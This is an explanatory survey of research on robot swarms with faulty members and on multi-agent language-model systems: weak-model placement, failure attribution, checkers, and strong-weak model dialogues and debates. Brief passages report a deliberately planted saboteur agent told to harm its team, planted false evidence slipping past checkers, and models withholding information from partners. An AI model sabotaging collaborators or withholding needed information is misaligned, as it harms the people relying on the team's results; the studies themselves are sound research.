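The researchers chose that limit to detect a fault they already knew about. A robot running at half speed could still reach 1.75 centimetres a second and might go undetected, although it would fall behind. A designer therefore needs to decide how much slowness the task can tolerate before setting a limit.

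Pausing also delays every healthy robot, so with few or no faulty robots, the pausing swarm moved more slowly than one that never paused. As the number of stuck robots rose, the swarm without pauses slowed sharply, while the pausing swarm kept its speed.

### The cost of flagging a healthy robot

Two healthy robots that pause at the same time see each other standing still, so each may treat the other as faulty. In a simulated fault-free swarm of 40, each robot wrongly suspected one to two neighbours on average, or 10% to 20% of those around it. If one robot in 20 were stuck, a robot with ten neighbours would have an average of 0.5 stuck neighbours, fewer than the one to two it wrongly suspected, so most of its suspects would be healthy.

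These mistakes can break up the swarm. When robots ignored every distant suspect, they lost the attraction that held them together and split into groups that moved in different directions. Shefi and colleagues reduced the damage by having each robot, at every time step, treat a suspect as faulty with a probability of one half and as healthy otherwise. A nearby suspect still repels others at full strength, but a distant one attracts them half as strongly on average. This worked better than halving both effects, and almost as well as perfect detection in a test with eight stuck robots.

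Reducing false alarms can disrupt the swarm's movement too much to be worthwhile. When robots drove for longer between pauses, the number of healthy neighbours each one suspected fell from 1.7 to 1.1, but the alignment of a fault-free swarm also fell, from 0.85 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best time to flag a worn robot also depends on what happens to it next. In *Anticipating Degradation*, robots that drove back to base for repair did best if they left when a motor or sensor had fallen to between 60% and 80% of its original condition. Leaving earlier interrupted their work too often, and leaving later made the journey harder. Robots that shut down where they stood did better to wait until 30% to 60%, because each one became an obstacle. Other robots spent more time near it as they drove round it, so they were more likely to fail there too and enlarge the blockage.

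### Ignore, wait for, route around or repair it

Ignoring a slow robot makes sense if it will not recover. If its weakness is temporary, the swarm can wait for it. Kedia, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-Weighted Flocking for Sailing Swarms under Dynamic Environmental Forcing*, simulated ten sailing robots that slowed down whenever the wind was unfavourable. Each robot gave a neighbour moving at speed v the weight

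w = 1/(v + ε)^γ,

where ε is a small constant. With γ = 1, a neighbour at half the speed counts about twice as much, and with γ = 2, about four times. Boats faster than their neighbours also eased their sails, which is a form of throttling.

Across four wind conditions, moderate weighting combined with this throttling kept the flock closer together, reduced dangerous approaches and improved alignment. Too much weight on slow boats can leave the flock compact but without a common direction. A robot with dead motors would make this anchoring worse, because its speed of zero would give it the largest weight.

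When a robot passes on faulty information, the others can route around it. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) simulated formations of 20 robots that learn their positions through a network leading back to a moving leader. Each robot prepares a backup path to the leader before any fault occurs. It compares the information from the two paths, switches to the backup if a statistical test finds a fault, and switches back when the fault clears. The formations held despite intermittent faults, and false alarms were rare. A false alarm should do less harm here than in Shefi and colleagues' swarm, because the suspected robot stays in the formation. But the method relies on a fault-free leader and does not move a stuck robot out of the way.

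A robot can be repaired only if it reaches someone who can fix it, so early warning matters. *Anticipating Degradation* compared robots that returned to base with robots that shut down on the spot while a replacement set out. With the study's detector and swarms of ten, returning to base brought in at least 65% more items than shutting down in every setting. But the detector typically flagged motors at 63% of their original condition, which suited returning to base and was too early for shutting down. When the shutdown method had perfect detection and its best threshold, the two methods came within 3% of each other in three settings. Returning to base kept a clear advantage only in the corridors with a relay, where it did 50% better.

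*Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) points out that detecting a faulty robot does not reveal what is wrong with it. The paper instead proposes adapting the swarm's behaviour until performance recovers. Compensating in this way is useful where nobody can reach the robots to repair them, and for faults that the designer did not foresee.

### Keep enough working robots

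Spare robots help once failed robots stop holding the others back. Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame (2019), in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms*, simulated swarms that build relay chains from a base to distant targets, with as many parallel links as the designer specifies. When a relay robot stops responding, the robots on either side of the gap move towards each other and reconnect. The swarms still reached their targets when up to 70% of the relay robots failed. In *Anticipating Degradation*, spares also protected the relay in the corridors. Motor faults in 40% of the robots cut the healthy robots' median from four items to one in a swarm of ten, but left it at five in a swarm of 20.

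The k-out-of-n model gives a first estimate of how many robots to send. Suppose five robots must still work after four hours, and robots run for eight hours on average before they fail. Ten robots have an 84% chance of meeting this requirement, and fifteen have a 99% chance. Both figures assume that failed robots drop out completely. If failed robots keep signalling in a swarm like that of Bjerknes and Winfield, a swarm of fifteen takes 22 minutes to break free of them, compared with 15 minutes for a swarm of ten.

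## Placing and strengthening a weaker model in a chain of language-model agents

Builders put weaker models into a chain because these models cost less and run faster. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave three models the same exam questions from the AGIEval benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92% of them correctly, at a median of 1.12 cents and 11.8 seconds per question. GPT-4o answered 44% correctly, at 0.06 cents and 0.7 seconds. Newer models have since overtaken both, but builders must still weigh accuracy against price and speed.

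Before paying for a better model, the builder needs to know which agent limits the chain.

### Trace failures to one agent

The error that makes a run fail may occur long before its effect is visible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked a film in it, and at step 19 the team reported five shared films instead of six. The step 16 error is decisive because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

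Builders can ask a language model, called a judge, to read the log and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Deng and colleagues compared ways of doing this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs that human experts had annotated. The table gives some results with GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| How the judge reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
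| One step after another | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and picks the step that best explains the failure. It still misses the decisive step almost half the time.

On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time, but the errors were artificially injected. Each of the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs was made by replaying part of a successful run and then adding a mistake. Xu and Gao (2026) showed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that such mistakes can be recognisable out of context. A simple word-based classifier that read each step on its own found the error in every run of one system and in 95% of runs of another.

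Xu and Gao also ran tests on a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors. A similar classifier found 66% of the injected errors but 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. A builder choosing a judge should therefore look at its score on natural errors.

More complete logs also make it easier to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 220 failed runs, which included everything each agent received as well as what it produced. A judge that could search these full logs and knew the correct answer to the task identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised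 step accuracy to 33%.

Some disagreement about which agent caused a failure comes from how the cause is defined. Suppose a writer agent invents a figure at step 3 and a checker agent approves it at step 5. By Deng and colleagues' definition, the writer made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker approved the figure. The builder could repair either agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and finds that models identify more of them when asked repeatedly.

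A judge that is often wrong about single runs can still find the agent that fails most. Suppose three agents cause 60%, 30% and 10% of failures, and the judge names the right agent 72% of the time and each of the other two 14% of the time. Over many failures, it will blame them for about 49%, 31% and 20%. The order is correct, although the differences look smaller than they are. If the judge is biased towards one role, such as the last in the chain, even the order may be wrong, so the builder should confirm the result by swapping the suspected agent's model.

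The diagnoses can also help without replacing any model. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026) trained a small model to trace failures. The performance of existing multi-agent systems improved by 4.8% to 14.2% when they were given its findings.

### Rule out bad instructions and poor coordination

A stronger model cannot make up for information it never receives. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures based on a close reading of 150 runs and then applied to more than 1,600 runs of seven systems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the work. For example, an agent with an ambiguous role may skip work that it assumes another agent will do, and replacing its model does not clarify which agent is responsible for that work.

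Other failures do involve a weak model, but there is an easier fix than replacing it with a stronger one. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a system that requires its model to use a fixed format when listing the agents it wants to recruit. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 53% of failures on a general knowledge benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. The system never produced an answer in those cases, so they are little evidence of how well the model could reason. A more tolerant format might have prevented many of them.

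Barrak measured how much the handover between agents can matter by comparing two versions of three-model chains. In each chain, the first model answered a multiple-choice question, the second answered it after seeing the first's answer, and the third reviewed the result and gave the final answer. In the simple version, each model received only the question and the current answer. In the structured version, software validated every output and passed it on in a consistent format.

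On PythonIO, a set of 127 programming questions, a chain with Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles scored 61% with simple handovers and 98% with structured ones. Most of this gain came from better first answers rather than from later agents correcting earlier ones. Claude's first answers were right 96% of the time in the structured chains, compared with 54% when it worked alone in the baseline test. The model and the questions were the same, so the instructions or the answer format probably caused most of the failures.

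Simple handovers also made the last model almost a weakest link in the strict sense. With Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o in the last, the chain scored 72% on PythonIO. Alone, GPT-4o scored 69% and Gemini 99%. GPT-4o was apparently replacing good answers with its own. With structured handovers, the same chain scored 98%.

### Choose the role that can take the weaker model

Barrak calls the three roles planner, executor and critic, although the planner only gives a first answer and does not divide up the work. Barrak tested eight combinations of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. Some differ in just one role, so comparing them can test the effect of swapping one model. The table shows how the structured chain's score changed, in percentage points, when a weaker model took over a role. LogiQA is a set of 283 logic questions.

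| Role and change of model | Other two roles | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Gemini to Claude | Gemini | −3.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Executor: Claude to GPT-4o | Claude | −3.0 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Critic: Gemini to GPT-4o | Gemini | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Barrak gives two different scores for the last chain on LogiQA, 82.28% and 85.51%. The table uses 85.51% because no whole number of correct answers out of 283 gives 82.28%.

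The best place for the weaker model was as critic, even though the change from Gemini to GPT-4o was the largest drop in quality on AGIEval. But the evidence is thin. The biggest effect in the table is eight questions out of 263, which could easily be chance, and nobody tested GPT-4o as planner with Gemini in both other roles.

Reversing the order gives similar results. With Gemini first, Claude second and GPT-4o last, the structured chain scored 92.4% on AGIEval, 99.2% on PythonIO and 83.7% on LogiQA. With GPT-4o first and Gemini last, it scored 90.9%, 99.2% and 80.6%. Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, because GPT-4o made errors in 40% of its first answers on AGIEval while Gemini made them in 7%. But these rates measure how well each model answers first, not how much the first role affects the result. When GPT-4o went first, the stronger models after it corrected most of its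 mistakes, and the chain was wrong on only 9% of the questions.

The study's repair rates require similar caution. As executor, Gemini had far fewer mistakes to correct than Claude, because Claude followed GPT-4o in one of its three chains and Gemini never did. Barrak called Gemini a weak corrector because it corrected a wrong first answer on only 1.3% of questions, compared with 10.0% for Claude. The harm rates better indicate the risk of a weak critic. As critic, GPT-4o spoiled a correct answer on 0.9% of questions and repaired a wrong one on 5.2%.

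A mixed chain is still not worth the money for questions that one strong model can answer. Gemini alone scored 92.4%, 99.2% and 84.5%, at least as high as the chain in which it went first, and that chain added the cost of running two more models. Mixing models saves money when the task has separate parts and the expensive model handles only some of them.

In such a task the planner probably matters more than it did in Barrak's tests. A critic can pick a different option in a multiple-choice question, but an executor given a bad plan may finish the wrong work before anyone notices. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. A builder who cannot run swap tests should therefore start with the strongest model as planner and try the weaker one in a role whose output is easy to check.

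### Strengthen one agent or divide its job

If the weak agent has to stay, training it for its own small job can be far more effective than training a model for the whole task. *Know the Ropes* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the knapsack problem, in which a solver picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The study divided a standard algorithm among three agents, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. For each new item, the Worker adds it to every combination found so far, and the Trimmer deletes the combinations that are too heavy. At the end, the Reporter picks the most valuable combination that remains.

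At first, the three agents together solved only 18% of problems with three items, while GPT-4o-mini alone solved 60%. Li and colleagues then tested each agent separately against known answers and found that the Trimmer was the bottleneck. It handled 54% of lists with up to eight combinations correctly, but only 5% of lists with 25 to 32. A problem with three items uses the Trimmer three times, and 0.54³ is about 16%, close to the group's 18%, so the Trimmer accounts for nearly all of the group's failures.

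They fine-tuned the Trimmer's model on 1,200 worked examples and left the other agents unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmer, lists of 1 to 8 combinations | 54% | 95% |
| Trimmer, lists of 25 to 32 combinations | 5% | 67% |
| Whole group, three items | 18% | 95% |
| Whole group, eight items | 4% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a single GPT-4o-mini on the whole problem helped much less, leaving it at 3% with eight items. The Trimmer's job is to compare each weight with a limit and remove duplicates, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error. Builders should therefore check whether a weak agent needs to be a language model before training it.

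The second experiment instead divided the bottleneck agent's job. The group had to assign workers to tasks at the lowest total cost, using a method that repeatedly adjusts a table of costs. Five agents running on o3-mini solved 78% of problems with 12 workers and 56% with 15. In separate tests on tables with 11 to 15 rows, the Cover Seeker was the weakest agent, scoring 84%. It had to find the fewest rows and columns that together contain every zero in the table, and its errors built up because the method calls it repeatedly.

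Li and colleagues replaced it with two agents. The Matcher finds the largest set of zeros in which no two share a row or column. The Painter then looks for the rows and columns, which is easier because a theorem guarantees that their number equals the number of zeros the Matcher found. The Matcher scored 100% on the larger tables and the Painter 97%. The group's success rate rose to 97% with 12 workers and 84% with 15.

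After the split, the Column Reducer had the lowest score of any agent on larger tables, at 92%. The group's average for 11 to 15 workers was also 92%, which suggests that the Column Reducer had become the new limit. A builder should therefore test each agent separately again after each repair. These tests require correct answers for every agent's part of the work, which are easy to generate for a mathematical puzzle but rarely available for a research report or a legal summary.

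### Give the weak agent more attempts

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, present WORC, which uses the kind of task to predict which agent will be weak and gives that agent more attempts. They tested it mainly on a chain of four agents that, in turn, gather information, interpret the problem, reason through the steps and write the solution. All four run on GPT-4o, so the weak agent is the one whose role the model performs badly, not one that runs on a weaker model.

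WORC works in four steps.

1. On ten sample questions from each benchmark, a search algorithm tries different weights for the four agents. A model scores their outputs, and the algorithm keeps the weights that go with the best results. A low weight marks a weak agent.
2. WORC describes each kind of task by the average meaning of its questions and by simple statistics, such as their length and the share of arithmetic symbols. A small neural network learns to predict the weights from this description.
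3. For a new task, the network predicts the weights, and WORC divides a budget of B extra attempts among the agents. An agent with weight wᵢ receives a share proportional to exp(τ(1 − wᵢ)), where τ controls how strongly the method favours weak agents.
4. Each agent sees its earlier attempts when it tries again. Another model then chooses the best attempt and passes it to the next agent.

If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, τ is 5 and there are eight extra attempts, the agents receive one, one, two and four of them respectively, after rounding.

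Bian and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and long texts.

| Chain of four agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra attempts | 77.4% |
| One extra attempt for every agent | 80.0% |
| Two extra attempts for each of the two weakest agents | 80.9% |
| WORC | 82.2% |

More than half of WORC's 4.8-point gain is therefore available without knowing which agent is weak. The second and third rows show the benefit of targeting most clearly, at 0.9 points, because both use four extra attempts. The best rival method, which breaks a problem into small independent steps, averaged 80.8%. In four multi-agent systems, WORC scored 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than majority voting.

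A builder with a short chain could reasonably start by giving every agent an extra attempt, and add the prediction step only if attempts take a lot of compute. Extra attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds and the model choosing between attempts can recognise a correct one. The untrained Trimmer got 5% of long lists right, so it would have needed about 14 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one correct list.

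### Add a checker and a retry

A checker can improve a weak stage without changing its model. Suppose that a stage succeeds with probability p. A checker catches a share c of its errors and wrongly rejects a share r of its good work. After a rejection, the stage tries once more, and the chain accepts the second result unchecked. The stage's new success rate is

p(1 − r) + [pr + (1 − p)c]p.

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability p, and a checker catches a share c of its errors but wrongly rejects a share r of its correct work. If rejected work gets one more attempt, which also succeeds with probability p, the overall success rate is p(1 − r) + [pr + (1 − p)c]p. The first term is the chance that the first attempt is correct and accepted, and the bracket is the chance that the first attempt is rejected. For p = 0.80, c = 0.70 and r = 0.05, the success rate is 0.76 + 0.18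 × 0.80 = 90.4%. If the checker catches only 20% of errors, the rate falls to 0.76 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 82.4%.

Subtracting p from the formula leaves a simple expression for the gain:

gain = p(1 − p)(c − r).

A checker helps only if it rejects a larger share of the bad outputs than of the good ones. A checker that rejects 20% of both is no better than rerunning the stage at random. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the stage succeeds half the time, so a checker adds little to a stage that is reliable or one that almost always fails.

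In the earlier example of a chain with stage success rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the better checker raises the chain's success rate from 75.2% to 85.0% if it checks the third stage, but only to 77.7% if it checks the second and 75.7% if it checks the first.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that fails on a task often fails again because the task is hard for it. If the retry succeeds on only half of the tasks that the stage first got wrong, and its overall success rate is still 80%, the better checker brings the stage to 86.5% instead of 90.4%. If the stage always repeats its mistakes, the checker adds nothing. Telling the stage what was wrong, or giving the retry to a stronger model, makes a repeated mistake less likely. A stronger model used only for retries works on just 18% of the tasks, which keeps most of the saving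 from using a cheaper model.

c also has to be measured on the stage's real mistakes. A checker built on the same model as the stage may overlook the same errors, and one that reads only the finished text may be unable to detect planted false evidence.

### Check before errors spread

The arrangement of the agents affects which errors go uncorrected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain that estimated a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain gave a confident answer anyway. The paper predicts this failure wherever agents work in a strict order and cannot verify what they receive. In groups whose members all read one another's answers, it instead predicts communication failures, such as a correct minority giving way to the majority.

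A builder can limit how much errors grow along a chain by checking each stage's work before the next stage uses it. Suppose five stages each succeed 95% of the time and the builder has the better checker from the last example. The table's figures are based on independent attempts and one retry after a rejection.

| Arrangement | Chain's success rate | Stage runs per task | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
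| No checker | 77.4% | 5.0 | 0 |
| One check at the end, with a retry of the whole chain | 88.8% | 6.0 | 1 |
| A check after every stage, with a retry of that stage | 90.8% | 5.4 | 5 |

Checking only the final result gives a success rate within two percentage points of checking every stage, with far fewer checks. It is the better choice when the final result is easy to test, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. But a final checker may struggle to spot a number misread four stages earlier. If it catches only 40% of the chain's errors, the success rate falls to 83.5%, and checking each stage becomes more useful.

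## Conversations between strong and weak models

In a chain, a weak agent affects only the agents after it. When agents must talk to reach agreement, each can influence all the others, so a weak model can also change how a strong one works.

### Mazes with half the map hidden

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents could make one move at a time, and only if both agreed. They had up to 50 turns and received no instructions on how to describe cells or moves.

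Each run's score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route to the goal and b is the distance left after the last valid move. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. Agents can average a moderate score while rarely reaching the goal. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of runs.

Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, but nearly all of them did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. The instructions may have added to this drop by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. Agents working alone received the same instruction, but they had no partner to share a map with.

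The table shows how some mixed pairs did. The number after each model is its score with a copy of itself.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger model speaks first | Weaker model speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1-mini (0.39) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3-mini (0.90) | GPT-4.1-mini (0.39) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 (0.99) | GPT-5-nano (0.38) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
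| Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.84) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36) | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Grok-3 (0.41) | GPT-4.1-mini (0.39) | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Most pairs scored between their two members, so the weaker model lowered the pair's score without strictly limiting it to its own level. The stronger model could veto any bad move, but it still couldn't see the half of the map that was hidden from it.

Some pairs did worse than two copies of their weaker member. Grok-3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.16 and never reached the goal when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which spoke first, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 when each was paired with a copy of itself.

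A weak model can do worse with a stronger partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.71 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation, but 0.54 when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Pro wrote short messages, which worked with a copy of itself but not with a weaker partner.

*GPTNT* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a game where one agent handles a bomb and another has the instructions for defusing it. With Gemini handling the bomb, the pair scored 19.1% when InternVL gave the instructions and 13.6% when GPT did, although GPT was better than InternVL in that role on average. When Qwen handled the bomb, a stronger partner helped somewhat, but Qwen never came close to the better bomb handlers. Scores from other pairings can be misleading, so a builder should test the models together in the roles they will have.

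### Why the strong model should speak first

When o3 opened the conversation, it defined a coordinate system, gave its starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed the next steps. GPT-4.1-mini opened by explaining the map's symbols but gave no coordinate system or clear starting position.

Psychologists use the term "grounding" for making sure that both sides understand a message the same way. In one run without grounding, a copy of Grok-3 wrote coordinates as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mistake.

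The opening message also influences how the partner writes. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style. It still proposed coordinates, but planned only the next few steps instead of trying to establish the whole map. When o3 spoke first, GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's coordinates.

Davidson and colleagues then tested when in a conversation a strong model helps most. In one version, o3 and a weak model talked for two, four, six or eight turns before a second copy of the weak model replaced o3. In the other, two copies of the weak model started the conversation, and o3 later replaced one of them.

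A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the weak models' results. The message gave them a shared way to describe the maze, which they then mostly had to follow. It could not contain the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. When o3 joined late instead, it helped less the longer the weak models had already talked. By then it had to work with their loose descriptions, and it probably copied their style as well.

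An analysis of 53 pairs supports this explanation. Runs averaged 0.75 when the agents planned more than three moves ahead and 0.47 when they planned step by step. Planning ahead brought no measurable benefit unless the agents had first aligned their maps. Stronger models plan ahead and align their maps more often. The analysis adjusts for model strength, but it cannot prove that better grounding caused the better scores. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports the same pattern in its mixed pairs. Successful pairs more often established common ground, asked for missing information, combined it and worked through the answer again.

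Speaking order made no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1, and the differences for the GPT-5 and Gemini pairs in the table are within the margin of error. Letting the stronger model open is still a sensible default, since it takes only one message and the pairs with the largest differences in the maze study did better that way. *When Order Matters* (2026) examines first-speaker bias in debates, using ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model.

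A strong model may need to be told to share information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave models a task in which helping others had no downside for the sender. Several widely used models withheld information, even though they understood the task and performed almost perfectly when software did the sharing for them. A small bonus for sharing improved their cooperation. Models that lacked the necessary skill benefited from an explicit protocol that broke the goal into steps. This suggests that a fixed format for the first message could also help a weak pair.

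### Teams that fail to follow their expert

In the maze, each agent had information that the other needed, but in other tasks one member already knows the answer and the rest only have to accept it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rest accept it. Four models answered alone, then discussed the task for four rounds in random speaking order. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

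Two of the tasks, borrowed from research on human teams, were to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In a third, the team ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers gave one member the information needed for a good ranking. The error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct place, so an item ranked third that belongs in first adds 2. The teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both.

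| Average error | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, not named | One expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so the discussion itself did no noticeable harm. Replacing three of them with models that lacked the information raised the error by at least 50%.

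Pappu and colleagues divided this loss into a failure to identify the expert and a failure to use its knowledge. When the team is told which member is the expert, any remaining loss comes from not using its knowledge. On the Moon and sea tasks, naming the expert changed the team's error by at most slightly more than a point, and the error remained more than ten points above the expert's. Naming the expert helped more on the candidates task, but the team's error was still almost twice the expert's.

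The original instructions told the team to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. An automated search for better wording reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6. The best instructions it found told members that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy, which comes close to excluding the other three members.

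### How compromise dilutes expertise

In one conversation about the Moon, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low in the ranking because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member agreed the point was valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used a language model to label such behaviour in 30 conversations per task. Groups that compromised more tended to fall further short of the expert's result (correlations with the shortfall of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the candidates task), while groups that deferred more to the expert tended to have a smaller shortfall (−0.44 and −0.68). The sea task showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. These correlations alone do not show that compromise caused the errors, but the improvement when members were instructed to copy the expert is better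 evidence, because the researchers changed the behaviour themselves.

Compromise does more harm in a larger team because, if all opinions count equally, the expert's has less weight. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it fifth. A team of two settles on ninth place, a team of four on seventh and a team of eight on sixth. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of these three sizes and found that the shortfall grew with size on all three tasks, even when the team knew who its expert was.

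Averaging also limits the damage a saboteur can do. If the item belongs in fifth place and a saboteur argues for 13th, a team of eight moves it by only one place. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's performance. The teams did almost as well as before. However, these teams had no expert, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. They also didn't test how a team would respond to a misaligned member with more plausible suggestions.

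Compromise is useful when members make errors in opposite directions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* tested teams on Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unknown quantities, where overestimates can cancel out underestimates. A team of five small models did better than its members. On tasks where the group has to pick one right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest.

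### Comparing a team with its best member

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. But they chose the best member separately for each question, so their standard includes nearly every question that any member answered correctly, which no single model in the team could match. The table adds a comparison with the model that did best on the whole benchmark.

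| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best answer per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

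When the teams didn't know which member was the expert, they came within two points of their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They were clearly behind only on MATH-500, where two of the four members solved fewer than 40% of the problems alone. When they knew the expert, they scored higher than the best single model on four of the five. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of these leads.

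The paper's summary reports a loss of 6.3% to 41.1% even when teams know their expert, but that range comes from teams that did not know. Teams that did know fell short of the best answer per question by 3.7% to 24.2%. Their results are also hard to reproduce in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which member to name as the expert for each question.

An owner who knows which model is best is therefore usually better off using it alone, since a discussion among four models takes far more compute and rarely does better. An owner who doesn't know which model is best can use discussion to get close to its performance. Discussion beat a simple majority vote on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the vote scored 14%, the discussion 28% and the best member 29%.

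These teams followed their strongest members much better than the teams that ranked items did. One likely reason is that members can compromise on a ranking but not on most of these questions. If one member answers B and another D, choosing C would not be a compromise. The benchmark teams also included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which may also explain some of the difference.

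### Debates that spoil correct answers

Discussion had worse results in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), which tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers twice. The table shows majority-vote accuracy before and after this debate for some of the groups, averaged over five runs with 100 questions.

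| Group | Common-sense questions | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% to 59.4% | 65.8% to 58.8% | 90.2% to 87.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% to 64.4% | 65.0% to 68.0% | 88.4% to 92.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% to 46.8% | 40.0% to 28.0% | 61.0% to 64.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% to 58.6% | 61.6% to 57.8% | 87.6% to 84.2% |

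Across all seven mixed groups and three kinds of question, accuracy fell in 15 of 21 cases and rose in six. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. A group of three copies of Llama also lost accuracy on every kind of question, so a weaker partner cannot be the whole explanation.

Wynn and colleagues found that models in a group changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected mistakes. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model shared it. A strong model is therefore most likely to give up a correct answer when weak models outnumber it, which is also when the group most depends on it to keep that answer.

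The mathematics scores suggest that debate can also do harm by leading the weak models to agree on the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote. Mistral alone solved only 34% of the problems, so two copies of it and GPT-4o-mini could have had a correct majority on at most 68%. Their vote still scored 90.2%, so a correct answer must often have won when all three answers differed. Mistakes therefore did little damage when the weak models made different ones.

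The researchers also told the models that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximise their points. This did not reliably reduce harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

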